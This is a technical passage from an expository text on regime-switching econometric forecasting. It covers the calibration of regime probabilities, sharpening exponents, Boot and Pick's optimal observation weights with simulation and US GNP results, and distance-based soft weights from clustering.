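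The RCM does not depend on whether the probabilities are right, so a model that is always certain and often wrong scores a perfect 0. Comparing it with the Brier score makes it more informative. If the weights w are calibrated, the Brier score should be close to the average of w(1 − w). A higher Brier score suggests overconfident weights, and a lower one suggests flat weights. In the invented record, the average of w(1 − w) is 0.1675, equivalent to an RCM of 67. The Brier score is 0.1225, well below that average, which suggests flat weights. The comparison should use the predicted probabilities that went into the forecasts instead of smoothed ones.

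A model with a poor RCM can still forecast well. One of the switching models for British rates had an RCM of 42, but over 30 months its root mean squared error was the lowest of the seven single-country models for that series and 4% below that of a linear autoregression. In the British models, the probability of staying in each regime was close to one half, so the weights on the two regimes' forecasts stayed fairly even, and a forecaster who committed to one regime would often have picked the wrong one.

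Chaudhary (2026), in *Multi-Scale Markov-Switching GARCH*, reports a similar contrast for the euro–dollar exchange rate, using a version of the RCM on which a perfect score is 100%. The daily model was the least sharp of three, at 27.6%, but had the best Brier skill score, a 21% improvement on always forecasting the base rate. The hourly model was sharper, at 54.0%, but its skill score was only 12%. This is weak evidence about calibration because Chaudhary scored the crisis-regime probabilities against unusually large price moves, as a substitute for the regime itself. Such moves make up about 15% of periods by definition, but the hourly model put only 2% of hours in the crisis regime.

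Outside a simulation, nobody observes the regime, so an analyst needs a substitute for it. This can be an official record, such as recession dates, or an observable event to which the model assigns a probability.

### What a wrong model does to the probabilities

A wrong noise variance can make the regime probabilities miscalibrated. In the running example, suppose that a few outliers have led the analyst to estimate the variance at 1 instead of 0.25, and that the new observation is −0.5. The correct filter lowers the probability of state 1 from 0.71 to 0.02. The analyst's filter lowers it only to 0.42, because the observation is much weaker evidence under the larger variance. For the next period, the analyst gives state 2 a weight of 0.51 when its true probability is 0.83. This weight is below 2p − 1, so the hard forecast has the smaller excess error, 0.11 compared with 0.42 for the soft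 forecast.

An estimate that is too small has the opposite effect. With a variance of 0.1 and an observation of 0, the analyst gives state 2 a weight of 0.65 for the next period, although its true probability is 0.43. The excess error is 0.19 for the soft forecast and 1.30 for the hard forecast, which picks the wrong state.

*Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models* (2024) points out that a wrong observation density also affects later dates, because it distorts the filtered distribution that the filter uses to make the next prediction. Bayesian probabilities for whole models can be overconfident too. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) describes cases in economics and neuroscience where one model received nearly all the probability although other measures did not strongly favor it, and where a moderate change in the data could shift that probability to another model.

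If the model is right, estimating its parameters adds little error to the regime probabilities. *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities* simulates series of 500 observations from two regimes whose means are two apart. The filtered probabilities from the estimated parameters had a mean squared error of about 0.001 relative to those from the true parameters. Even if all of that error reached the forecast, it would add only about 0.004 to an MSFE of about 1. Fitting the wrong rule for how the transition probabilities change over time altered the MSFE by less than 2%, and the correct rule did not always do better. The transition probabilities varied only moderately in these simulations, so a constant was a fair approximation.

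Wrong assumptions about how long regimes last can leave the classification of past dates almost intact. *Hidden semi-Markov models with inhomogeneous state dwell-time distributions* (2024) fitted models with incorrect duration assumptions to simulated data and computed the most probable sequence of states under each. The lengths of the spells in that sequence were close to the true ones, even though the lengths implied by the fitted model were clearly off. Forecasters can use the same comparison to check the weights. If the spells in the most probable sequence last much longer than the fitted transition probabilities imply, the predicted probabilities are probably too flat, and committing to the most likely regime might do better.

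Leaving out part of the switching does more harm. In one experiment in *On Bayesian Filtering for Markov Regime Switching Models* (2024), monetary policy and volatility each followed their own regimes, and the error in the smoothed probability of the policy state rose when the fitted model included only one of the two processes. Too few regimes can also go unnoticed. *Modelling Large Dimensional Datasets with Markov Switching Factor Models* (2022) shows that a process with three regimes has equivalent two-regime representations. One of the two regimes then combines two of the original three, so a hard forecast that selects it is itself an average over those two.

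On real data, the probabilities can depend heavily on the specification. *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (2026) compares several models of the US economy on data for 1972–2019. One autoregressive version gave a recession probability of 0.85 for the first quarter of 1980, when a recession began, while the others gave almost zero. But it also gave 0.99 for the first quarter of 1981, during an expansion. That false signal disappeared in another sample. In *Dating US Business Cycles with Macro Factors*, Fossati (2015) also found that recession probabilities from Markov-switching models behaved very differently from those of probit models, which are regressions for yes-or-no outcomes. When a model gives the wrong regime a probability of 0.99, the soft and hard forecasts are wrong by almost the same amount.

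Direct tests of calibration are rare. Zając and Dyrek (2026) write in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* that earlier studies of regimes in asset allocation evaluated the portfolios built from the probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves. They fitted a two-regime model to weekly returns on the Nasdaq-100 stock index and re-estimated it every 13 weeks. For 1,771 weeks from 1992 to 2026, they compared its forecasts with what the index did over the next four weeks.

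The model had no skill in predicting whether the index would fall. Its probabilities ranged from 0.35 to 0.60, but the observed frequencies stayed around 0.37 whatever the probability. It did much better on falls of more than 10%, which followed 4.5% of the weeks. Those probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, and their Brier score was 0.039, against 0.043 for using the historical frequency as the forecast.

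The regimes differed more in volatility than in average return. The weekly means were 0.45% and −0.39%, and the standard deviations were 2.3% and 5.5%. Because the means were so close relative to the noise, committing would raise the MSFE of a one-week return forecast by about 1% at most, even with correct probabilities. A difference between soft and hard forecasts would therefore be hard to detect in index returns, and good calibration for large falls is weak evidence about the weights in a model of output growth.

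### Sharpening the weights

A forecaster with flat weights can sharpen them without committing fully. The method raises each probability to a power γ, the sharpening exponent, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

wⱼ = pⱼ^γ / Σᵢ pᵢ^γ

An exponent γ of 0 gives equal weights, and an exponent of 1 gives the ordinary soft forecast. As γ grows, the weights approach those of the hard forecast. With two states, the new odds are the original odds raised to the power γ. A weight of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, so an exponent of 2 raises the odds to 16 to 1 and the weight to 0.94.

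In the invented record above, an exponent of 2 turns the five weights into 0.60, 0.78, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.997. These are close to the observed frequencies, and the average excess error falls from 0.0095 D² to about 0.0002 D². Sharpening gives the mixture the hard forecast's advantage where the regime is nearly certain, without its large losses elsewhere.

To fit the exponent, the forecaster needs the regime-specific forecasts and predicted probabilities for a run of past dates, all calculated from the data available at the time. The forecaster then tries a range of exponents and keeps the one with the lowest MSFE. This requires observing the series but not the regimes. The fitted exponent also depends on error in the predictors. If both predictors are imprecise, the best weights are more even than the probabilities, so the exponent can be below 1 even when the probabilities are calibrated.

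Dates when the regimes' forecasts are close together, or when the weights are near one half or one, provide little information about the exponent because changing it barely affects the forecast. If there are few other dates, the estimate will be unstable, and an exponent near 1 is safer.

The exponent cannot correct a constant lean towards one regime, because it leaves a weight of one half unchanged. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, can correct both faults by fitting a logistic regression of past outcomes on the log odds of the stated probabilities. Its slope works like the sharpening exponent, and its intercept shifts all the log odds by the same amount. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never slopes downwards.

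More flexible corrections can make the forecasts worse. Zając and Dyrek applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the switching model's forecasts of a fall in the index, and the Brier score rose slightly, from 0.232 to 0.235 and 0.234 respectively. For falls of more than 10%, the recalibrated probabilities were too high in the top tenth of forecasts. A simpler correction worked on another model, based on news headlines. Its average forecast probability of a fall was 0.48, while the actual frequency was 0.38. Shifting its log odds to match the long-run frequency reduced the average calibration error from 0.10 to 0.015. A regime forecaster could likewise shift the regime weights until their average matches the regimes' long-run probabilities, if those are reliable.

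An exponent, called a learning rate, can also go inside the filter, on the density of each new observation. A value below 1 makes the filter react less to new data. In the running example, a learning rate of one half leaves the filtered probability of state 1 at 0.62 after an observation of 0, instead of 0.52. Doubling the noise variance in the filter has the same effect. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) includes a test on a hidden Markov model that wrongly assumes equal observation variances for known and missing states. A learning rate doesn't change the transition probabilities, so if the weights are flat because the staying probabilities are too low, the forecaster should correct those probabilities or sharpen the final weights.

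## Should the observations used for fitting be reweighted too?

Sharpening changes the weights on the regimes' forecasts but not the forecasts themselves. Those come from regressions, in which the analyst can also reweight the past observations. Boot and Pick derived the observation weights that minimise the MSFE of a switching model. If the states are known, these weights beat standard practice only in small samples. If the states are uncertain, the gain reached 15% in some groups of simulated samples and 3 to 4% for US GNP. Boot and Pick conclude that the gain under uncertainty persists however large the sample, but this is not true when the model is correct and the state probabilities come from it.

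### Writing the forecast as an average of past observations

In the simplest switching model there are no lags, and each observation is the mean of its regime plus noise. With standard fitting, each estimated mean is an average of the observations, weighted by smoothed probabilities, and the soft forecast averages these means. An average of averages is itself a weighted average of the observations:

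forecast = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_T y_T

Here T is the number of observations, and the weights sum to one. Boot and Pick keep this form and look for the weights that give the smallest MSFE.

The same weights work in a model with lags if the lag coefficients do not switch, because the analyst can subtract the estimated lag terms first. In the running example, yₜ − 0.2yₜ₋₁ has a mean of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2.

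### If the states are known

Suppose the analyst knows the regime at every past date and in the next period. The standard method then averages the n past observations from next period's regime and ignores the m observations from the other one. The estimated mean is unbiased, but its variance is 1/n times the noise variance, which is large if the regime is rare. Giving the other regime's observations some weight lowers the variance but adds bias.

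Let d be the gap between the two means in noise standard deviations, and let the noise variance be the same in both regimes. The optimal weights are then

each observation from the forecast regime: (1 + md²)/(T + nmd²)

each observation from the other regime: 1/(T + nmd²)

For example, suppose that 5 of 50 observations come from the forecast regime and the means are half a standard deviation apart. Each of the 5 gets a weight of 0.115 and each of the other 45 gets 0.009, so those 45 together have 42% of the total weight. Compared with using only the 5, this weighting lowers the variance of the estimate from 0.20 to 0.07 and raises the squared bias from zero to 0.04. The MSFE falls from 1.20 to 1.12, a ratio of 0.93.

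Boot and Pick calculate this ratio, optimal over standard, for several gaps and regime shares. With 50 observations it is:

| Gap (noise standard deviations) | 10% of observations in forecast regime | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.927 | 0.981 |
| 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The gains are largest where the regimes barely differ. At a gap of zero the regimes are the same, so the best forecast is the mean of the whole sample. At a gap of 2, half that of the running example, the borrowed observations get only 5% of the weight when the regime is rare, and the gain is under 1%.

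Borrowing can reduce only the estimation error, so the gain vanishes in large samples. With 50 of 500 observations in the forecast regime, the standard MSFE is 1.02, and knowing the mean exactly would lower it only to 1. At a gap of 0.5, the ratio is then 0.999 instead of 0.929.

In this setting, reweighting the regimes' forecasts can do everything that reweighting the observations can. The 42% is also the best weight on the other regime's forecast when that regime has zero probability of occurring, given the error variances of the two estimated means.

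With three regimes, the best forecast can weight all observations equally, whichever regime they come from. Suppose that 20 of 100 observations come from the regime being forecast and 40 from each of the others, whose means are 2.5 standard deviations below and above its mean. Giving every observation a weight of 0.01 is then best, because the biases from the two outer regimes cancel. The MSFE is 1.01, compared with 1.05 for the standard method.

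If the upper mean is only 1 standard deviation above the middle one, an observation from the upper regime should get more weight (0.0138) than one from the forecast regime (0.0114). The extra weight offsets the larger bias from the lower regime. When the other two means lie on the same side of the forecast regime, observations from the more distant regime can get negative weights.

The two-state weights come from earlier work on structural breaks, which are one-off changes in a model's coefficients. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) proposed using all the data, with a different weight for each interval between breaks. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derived the optimal weights for a break at a known date. These formulas match the ones above because only the number of observations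 in each regime matters, not their order. With 100 observations, 5 of them after a break of half a standard deviation, the optimal weights give an MSFE 10% below that of the full-sample mean. Using the post-break data alone reduces it by only 3%.

In practice the analyst has to estimate the break date, and Pesaran and colleagues found that this can make the forecasts much worse. An error in the date changes the weights by order 1/T, while an error in the size of the break changes them only by order 1/T². They therefore averaged the optimal weights over all possible break dates, treating each date as equally likely. In forecasts of output growth for nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, these robust weights improved on equal weighting more than the other methods did.

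### If the states are uncertain

In a switching model, the state probabilities measure the uncertainty about dates, and Boot and Pick use them to derive a new set of weights. Let rₜ be the probability of state 1 at date t, r̄ its average over the sample, and p the predicted probability of state 1 for the next period. The standard soft forecast gives each observation a weight of

wₜ = 1/T + (p − r̄)(rₜ − r̄) / [T r̄(1 − r̄)]

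To get a formula of similar simplicity for the optimal weights, Boot and Pick assume that rₜ(1 − rₜ) has the same value, u, at every date. In large samples the optimal weight is then

wₜ = 1/T + (p − r̄)(rₜ − r̄) / {T [r̄(1 − r̄) − u]}

The formulas differ only by the u in the denominator. It makes the denominator smaller, so the optimal weights vary more between dates that resemble the forecast period and dates that do not. If every state is certain, u is zero and the formulas are identical.

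The standard weights would be too even. In the running example, the state means are 1 and −1. Suppose a panel of calibrated experts gives state 1 a probability of 0.8 on half the dates and 0.2 on the other half. The observations average 0.6 on the first set of dates and −0.6 on the second, because each set contains some observations from the wrong state. The standard estimate of state 1's mean is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the estimate for state 2 is −0.36, so the estimated gap between the means is 0.72 when the true gap is 2.

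If p is 0.8, the standard forecast is 0.8 × 0.36 − 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.22, although the true conditional mean is 0.6. With 100 observations, the standard method gives a weight of 0.0136 to each date with a probability of 0.8 and 0.0064 to each of the others. The optimal weights are 0.02 and zero, which give the correct forecast of 0.6 on average. With the running example's noise variance of 0.25, the MSFE falls by 14%, from 1.04 to 0.89. More data would not help the standard forecast, because its estimates are biased and would stay at 0.36 and −0.36.

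With the optimal weights, the forecast equals the prediction at p from a least-squares regression of the series on rₜ, because r̄(1 − r̄) − u is the variance of the probabilities across dates. Keeping the standard estimates of the means and moving the regime weight further from its average gives the same forecast. In the example, state 1's weight would go from 0.8 to 1.33 and state 2's from 0.2 to −0.33. Reweighting the observations is thus a strong form of sharpening, and it can move the weights further than a hard forecast does.

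For 100 observations and a gap of 3, Boot and Pick calculate a gain of up to 11.3%. The gain is largest at intermediate uncertainty and disappears if the states are certain. It also disappears if the probabilities never change, because they then carry no information about which observations to prefer.

### Where the probabilities come from

The derivation takes the probabilities as given and assumes that the noise in an observation is unrelated to the probability of its state. That is reasonable if the probabilities come from experts who have not seen the observation, and Boot and Pick mention expert surveys as a possible source. But a switching model calculates its smoothed probabilities from the observations themselves.

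This changes the running example. If the two states are equally likely before the observation arrives, the filter gives state 1 a probability of 0.8 only when the observation, net of the lag term, is about 0.17. Observations with that probability therefore average about 0.17, not 0.6. Observations near 1 get probabilities near 1 and dominate the estimate of state 1's mean.

The bias disappears in general, not just in this case. Let sₜ be 1 if the process is in state 1 at date t and 0 otherwise. The smoothed probability rₜ is the expected value of sₜ given the data. Because yₜ is part of those data, rₜyₜ and sₜyₜ have the same average. In a large sample, weighting the observations by correct smoothed probabilities therefore gives the same regime mean as knowing the states would. The weighting doesn't pull the estimated means together, so the optimal weights have no such bias to correct.

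In a correct model with consistent estimates, the standard soft forecast therefore approaches the conditional mean, and its MSFE approaches the minimum, noise + p(1 − p)D². Boot and Pick derive the same limit for their optimal weights. In the abstract of the published version, however, they say that forecasts improve substantially "even in large samples". *Forecasting with Markov switching models*, a short web summary of the work, also calls the improvement dramatic and says it holds asymptotically. These statements are right when the probabilities come from an outside source and may be right when the model is misspecified, but they are wrong when the probabilities come from a correct model itself.

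The new weights would in fact do some harm there. A regression of the series on smoothed probabilities overstates the gap by a factor of 1/(1 − k), where

k = average of rₜ(1 − rₜ) / [r̄(1 − r̄)]

This k measures state uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. When the two regimes are equally common, it equals Ang and Bekaert's regime classification measure divided by 100. If k is 0.20, the regression overstates the gap by 25%. If the gap is 3 noise standard deviations, the average probability is 0.5 and the predicted probability is 0.8, this overstatement raises the MSFE by about 2%.

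Analysts can avoid the problem by regressing the series on predicted probabilities, each calculated before its observation arrived. If those probabilities are calibrated, the slope estimates the true gap between the regimes' means. A slope well above the gap between the fitted means suggests that the fitted forecasts are too close together or their weights too flat, in which case some stretching would help.

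### What the simulations show

Boot and Pick tested three sets of weights on simulated data. The plug-in weights come from putting the probabilities into the formula for known states. The probability-based weights allow for uncertainty but treat the states at different dates as independent. The chain-based weights also allow for uncertainty, but use the estimated transition matrix to account for how the states at different dates are related.

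The table gives the MSFE of each forecast relative to the standard soft forecast, for two regimes with equal noise variances. Each sample had 200 observations, and there were 10,000 replications. The rows sort the samples by k, calculated from the fitted probabilities.

| State uncertainty k | Probability-based, gap 1 | Probability-based, gap 2 | Probability-based, gap 3 | Chain-based, gap 3 | Plug-in, gap 3 |
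|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 1.004 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.025 | 1.000 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 1.007 | 0.989 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 1.004 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 1.009 | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.953 | 1.005 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 1.009 | 0.940 | 0.845 | 0.921 | 1.003 |

The table appears to contradict the argument about large samples. The data came from the same kind of switching model that was fitted, yet the probability-based weights reduced the MSFE by up to 15.5%. The gain also did not shrink as the samples grew. For the same gap and uncertainty, Boot (2017), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting under Regime Switching, Structural Breaks and High-dimensional Data*, reports ratios of 0.890 with 50 observations, 0.892 with 100 and 0.845 with 200.

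But the regimes also lasted longer in the larger samples. Boot and Pick set the probability of leaving a regime to 2/T, so the probability of staying was 0.96 with 50 observations and 0.99 with 200. A typical sample had about two changes of regime whatever its length, so the transition probabilities remain poorly estimated even when T is large. The large-sample argument concerns a fixed process, which keeps switching as T grows.

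The sorting also matters. With a gap of 3 and a staying probability of 0.99, the true state is obvious at nearly every date. Even if each regime had probability one half at the five dates around each of two switches, k would be only 0.05 for equally common regimes. A sample with a fitted k above 0.3 must therefore be unusual, because either one regime hardly occurred or the estimation went wrong.

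Stretching the weights helps when the fitted means are too close together, which probably explains the large gains. Boot and Pick note that the estimated gap was sometimes too small in these settings. In the top row, where the fitted model matches the process that generated the data, the gain at a gap of 3 is 0.1%. At a gap of 1, where high uncertainty is more often genuine, the probability-based weights did slightly worse than the standard ones in every row.

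The simulations support reweighting as a remedy for poor fits in samples with few switches, but the gains were smaller in more complicated models. Doubling the noise variance in one regime raised the best ratio from 0.845 to 0.889. With 100 observations, a gap of 3 and k between 0.2 and 0.3, Boot found a ratio of 0.920 without lags, 0.944 with two lags and a switching intercept, and 0.974 with two lags and a switching mean.

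### US GNP

Boot and Pick then forecast quarterly US GNP growth for 124 quarters, from the second quarter of 1983 to the first quarter of 2014. Each quarter they re-estimated models with two or three regimes and up to four lags, using the data up to that point. They forecast with whichever model had the lowest past MSFE under standard weights, which was always the one with three regimes, a switching mean and one lag. They chose a linear autoregression for comparison in the same way.

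| Forecast period | Plug-in / standard | Probability-based / standard | Chain-based / standard | Standard / linear | Chain-based / linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–2014 | 1.001 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.958 |
| 1983–1993 | 1.002 | 0.875 | 0.898 | 0.849 | 0.763 |
| 1993–2003 | 1.000 | 1.021 | 0.989 | 1.091 | 1.080 |
| 2003–2014 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.965 | 1.023 | 0.988 |

Over the whole period, the probability-based weights reduced the MSFE by 3.0% and the chain-based weights reduced it by 4.1%. Both reductions are statistically significant. The plug-in weights left the MSFE unchanged, because putting uncertain probabilities into the known-state formula makes the weights more equal, which cancels any improvement the formula might have brought.

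Almost all of the improvement came from a lower variance of the forecast errors. The squared bias was already small and fell slightly. Boot and Pick suggest that uncertainty about the model had biased the standard forecast. If so, the gain comes from correcting for misspecification. A sharpening exponent fitted to past forecasts might produce a similar gain, but they did not test this.

The evidence that switching forecasts beat linear ones is weaker. The standard switching forecast only matched the linear one over the full period, and the 4.2% advantage of the chain-based weights is not significant and comes mostly from the first decade. Between 1993 and 2003, every switching forecast did 8 to 11% worse than the linear model. When Boot and Pick varied the start of the evaluation period, the chain-based weights significantly improved on the standard ones in one of two tests, but no switching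 forecast significantly beat a linear autoregression.

Boot and Pick attribute the weak results in the middle decade to the regime that prevailed then. The average probability of the middle regime was 0.65 in the first decade and 0.83 in the second. Equal weights are close to optimal for a middle regime, and a linear model comes close to equal weighting with far fewer parameters to estimate. According to *Forecasting with Markov switching models*, this largely explains the poor record of switching models, because most evaluations cover the calm decades before the 2008 financial crisis. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the middle regime's probability was just as high after 2003, at 0.84, but the standard switching forecast was only 2% worse than the linear model, compared with 9% in the decade before.

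### Several series at once

*Forecasting Markov switching vector autoregressions* (Cavicchioli, 2025) extends the method to models of several series, in which the lag coefficients may switch too. The weights minimise the sum of the series' MSFEs. One version requires the weights to sum to one, as Boot and Pick do, and the other leaves them unrestricted.

Cavicchioli simulated two series with two regimes, 5,000 times for each design. When only the intercepts and noise variances switched, the results resembled Boot and Pick's. With 200 observations, forecasts using the unrestricted weights had an MSFE 0.91 to 1.04 times that of the standard forecast, and those using the restricted weights did up to 16% worse than the standard forecast. With 1,000 observations, the ratios for the unrestricted weights ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. When the lag coefficients also switched, the ratios fell to 0.11–0.91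 with 200 observations and 0.05–0.38 with 1,000.

Ratios as low as 0.05 are not credible if the soft forecast they are measured against was calculated properly. With 1,000 observations from the model being fitted, the standard forecast should be close to the best possible one, so no competitor could have a twentieth of its error. The standard forecasts may have been miscalculated. Cavicchioli states that the standard weights in a model with lags do not sum to one, and that with two series and one lag they sum to nearly three. But the paper's own formula implies that they sum to exactly one whenever the regressions include an intercept. If the calculations used weights that summed to three, the standard forecasts would have been far off in level, and almost any alternative would have looked much better.

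The application to US data has a similar problem. Cavicchioli modelled the three-month Treasury bill rate and the term spread with monthly data from 1970 to 2023, and evaluated forecasts from 2003 onwards. Forecasts using the unrestricted weights had an MSFE 84% below the standard forecast's, and those using the restricted weights 41% below. But the estimated probabilities of staying in each regime are 0.69 and 0.31, so persistence is zero and the predicted regime probabilities never change. In a model without lags, the standard and optimal formulas would then both give every observation the same weight. Better use of the regime probabilities can hardly explain an 84% reduction, and the paper does not compare its forecasts with those of a linear model.

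## How can weights be built from distances to prototype states?

So far, the state probabilities have come from a switching model or a panel of experts. Forecasters can also find regimes by clustering. They describe each date by several observed variables, such as growth, inflation and unemployment, and an algorithm sorts the dates into clusters. The best-known algorithm, k-means, searches for K centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each date to its nearest centre. Each centre is a prototype state, a typical point for its regime. The forecaster then fits a forecasting equation to the dates in each cluster.

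A hard forecast uses the equation of the cluster whose centre is nearest to the latest observation. A soft forecast needs weights, which k-means does not provide. Because k-means assumes no noise distribution, there is no likelihood to put into Bayes's rule, so the forecaster must choose a formula to turn the distances into weights. Some common formulas give weights that are far too even, and a hard forecast can then be more accurate.

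### Four formulas

Write dⱼ for the distance from the latest observation to centre j. Inverse-distance weights are

wⱼ = dⱼ^(−a) / Σᵢ dᵢ^(−a)

A centre twice as far away gets half the weight when the power a is 1, and a quarter when a is 2. Applying a sharpening exponent to these weights is the same as multiplying a by that exponent.

Fuzzy c-means is a clustering method that produces weights, called memberships, along with the centres. It chooses both to minimise the sum, over all dates and centres, of wⱼ^m × dⱼ², where m is a fuzziness parameter greater than 1. If m were 1, the sum for each date would be a weighted average of its squared distances, and putting all the weight on the nearest centre would minimise it. A larger m makes small weights cheap, so the minimum spreads the weight over several centres. For given centres, the solution that Cortese, Pievatolo and Alessi (2025) quote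 in *Fuzzy Jump Models for Soft and Hard Clustering of Multivariate Time Series Data* is

wⱼ = dⱼ^(−2/(m−1)) / Σᵢ dᵢ^(−2/(m−1))

These are inverse-distance weights with a power of 2/(m − 1), so setting m to 3 gives inverse distance and setting it to 2 gives inverse squared distance. As m falls towards 1, the weight on the nearest prototype approaches 1, and as m grows, all the weights approach 1/K. Otranto and Scaffidi Domianello (2025) note in *On using fuzzy clustering for detecting the number of states* that no theoretical criterion exists for choosing m, and they follow the custom of setting it to 2.

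The Gaussian posterior brings back a likelihood by assuming that each cluster is a normal cloud around its centre. If cluster j has a standard deviation of σⱼ in every direction and contains a share πⱼ of the dates, then with n variables

wⱼ is proportional to πⱼ × σⱼ^(−n) × exp(−dⱼ² / 2σⱼ²)

This is the Hamilton filter's use of Bayes's rule, with the regime's overall share in place of its predicted probability.

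The linear rule subtracts each distance's share of the total from one. With S for the sum of the distances,

wⱼ = (1 − dⱼ/S) / (K − 1)

The division by K − 1 makes the weights sum to one.

Suppose the latest observation is at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the centres of three regimes, which predict 2, 0 and −2. The Gaussian row assumes equal shares and unit variances, and the last column treats that row's weights as the true probabilities.

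| Rule | Nearest | Middle | Farthest | Forecast | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse distance (m = 3) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Inverse squared distance (m = 2) | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian posterior | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.45 |
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.13 |

The forecasts differ by more than a factor of three, although they use the same distances and predictors. The hard forecast has a much smaller error than the linear rule or plain inverse distance, and only the inverse squared weights have a smaller error than the hard forecast.

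The linear rule also limits the weight on any regime to 1/(K − 1), which an observation gets when it is exactly on that regime's centre and its distance is therefore zero. This limit is 1 with two regimes, 0.5 with three and 0.25 with five. With five regimes, the largest weight therefore lies between 0.20 (equal weighting) and 0.25. If the other four centres are equally far away, an observation on a centre gets a weight of 0.25 for its own regime and 0.19 for each of the others.

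Of the four formulas, only the Gaussian posterior gives probabilities, and only if its assumptions hold. A fuzzy membership solves a minimisation problem that does not require it to match how often a regime occurs. Otranto and Scaffidi Domianello found in simulations that fuzzy clustering reproduces the Hamilton filter's inference about the states, but they assigned each date to its most likely state under both methods before comparing them. Memberships of 0.55 and 0.95 would both agree with a filtered probability of 0.90 on that test, so the result supports using the clusters for a hard forecast more than using the memberships as weights.

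### What distances leave out

A rule that uses only distances does not reflect how common each regime is, so it gives two regimes equal weights when an observation is midway between their centres. If the regimes prevail 75% and 25% of the time, as in the running example, and their clusters are equally spread out, the correct weights for that observation are 0.75 and 0.25.

The spread of each cluster also matters. Suppose a calm regime has a standard deviation of 1, a crisis regime has a standard deviation of 3, and a single variable lies 3 units from the calm centre and 4 from the crisis centre. Inverse distance gives the calm regime a weight of 0.57. But the observation is three standard deviations from the calm centre and only 1.3 from the crisis centre. With equal shares, the Gaussian posterior gives the crisis regime a probability of 0.93.

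Vercellino (2026) allows for both in *Conditional Regime Analog Forecasting with Trajectories*, where the score for assigning an observation to a regime is

log πⱼ − ½(distance/σⱼ)² − log σⱼ

This score is the logarithm of the Gaussian posterior for one variable, up to a constant. Vercellino uses it to make a hard assignment to the regime with the highest score, but exponentiating and rescaling the scores would give soft weights.

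Distances also don't account for persistence, so k-means would find the same clusters if the dates were in random order. Statistical jump models add a fixed penalty to the k-means objective for each change of regime, which, according to *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals* (2024), accounts for the persistence of financial regimes. A single odd month then counts as a new regime only if the fit improves by more than the penalty.

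The original jump models assign each date to a single regime. A later version, in *Identifying patterns in financial markets* (2024), estimates probabilities but includes a penalty that pushes them towards 0 or 1. This helps identify regimes, but it makes the weights overconfident when the regime is uncertain. Cortese and colleagues instead combine the fuzzy c-means objective with a penalty on changes in the weights from one date to the next.

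They tested this fuzzy jump model on simulated series in which the true state probabilities moved slowly over time. With two states, five variables and 1,000 dates, the mean squared errors of the estimated probabilities were:

| Method | Uncertain states | Nearly certain states |
|---|---|---|
| Hard clustering | 0.145 | 0.024 |
| Jump model with probabilities | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Fuzzy jump model | 0.024 | 0.010 |

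Multiplying these errors by D² gives the excess error of a forecast that averages two correct predictors with those weights. When the states were uncertain, fuzzy weights would have produced about a sixth of the excess error that hard labels would. When the states were nearly certain, the two soft methods were about equally good. With three uncertain states, the fuzzy model's advantage over the other soft method fell from about 60% to a third.

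The best fuzziness parameter was 1.25 when the states were uncertain and 1.01 when they were nearly certain, both well below the customary 2. A forecaster would have to choose the parameter without knowing the true probabilities.

### Scaling and the number of variables

Distances depend on the variables' units. If one variable is inflation in percent and another is employment in thousands, employment will determine almost the whole distance. Analysts usually scale each variable to have a variance of one. But if the data set has twenty employment series and one inflation series, employment still enters the distance twenty times and inflation only once.

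The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the covariance matrix Σ of the variables:

d² = (x − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the observation and μ is the centre. For example, two standardised variables might have a correlation of 0.9. One observation is one unit above the centre on both variables, and another is one unit above on the first and one unit below on the second. Both are at an ordinary distance of 1.41 from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because variables this closely related rarely move in opposite directions. If each cluster has its own covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance also adjusts for the clusters' different spreads.

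Having many variables is also a problem, because each one adds noise to the distance from every centre, including the correct one, which makes the distances more alike. Suppose two centres are four noise standard deviations apart, like the intercepts in the running example, and each of n variables has unit noise variance. An observation from the first regime has an average squared distance of n from its own centre and n + 16 from the other.

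With one variable, the squared distances to the correct and incorrect regimes' prototypes are 1 and 17, and the inverse squared rule gives the correct regime a weight of 0.94. With 61 variables, the squared distances are 61 and 77, and the weight falls to 0.56, or 0.53 under the plain inverse rule. But the regimes are still just as easy to distinguish, because the Gaussian posterior depends on the difference between the squared distances, which is 16 in both cases. It gives the correct regime a probability of 0.9997 each time. To match that with 61 variables, inverse-distance weights would need a power of about 69, or an m of 1.03.

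Crowding of this kind probably explains what Cortese and colleagues saw in financial data. They used ten variables (the daily returns and recent volatility of five assets) and found that the weights quickly became almost equal once m reached 1.25. They chose m = 1.1. When they used five variables to describe an asteroid's orbit, values of m from 1.01 to 2 gave almost the same assignments. A value of m that works well on one data set can therefore give useless weights on another.

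### Repairing the weights

Distances give weights for the current period, but a forecast needs weights for the next one. Multiplying by a transition matrix converts one to the other, as in a switching model. If the distance weights in the running example are 0.4 and 0.6, state 1 gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.47 for the next period.

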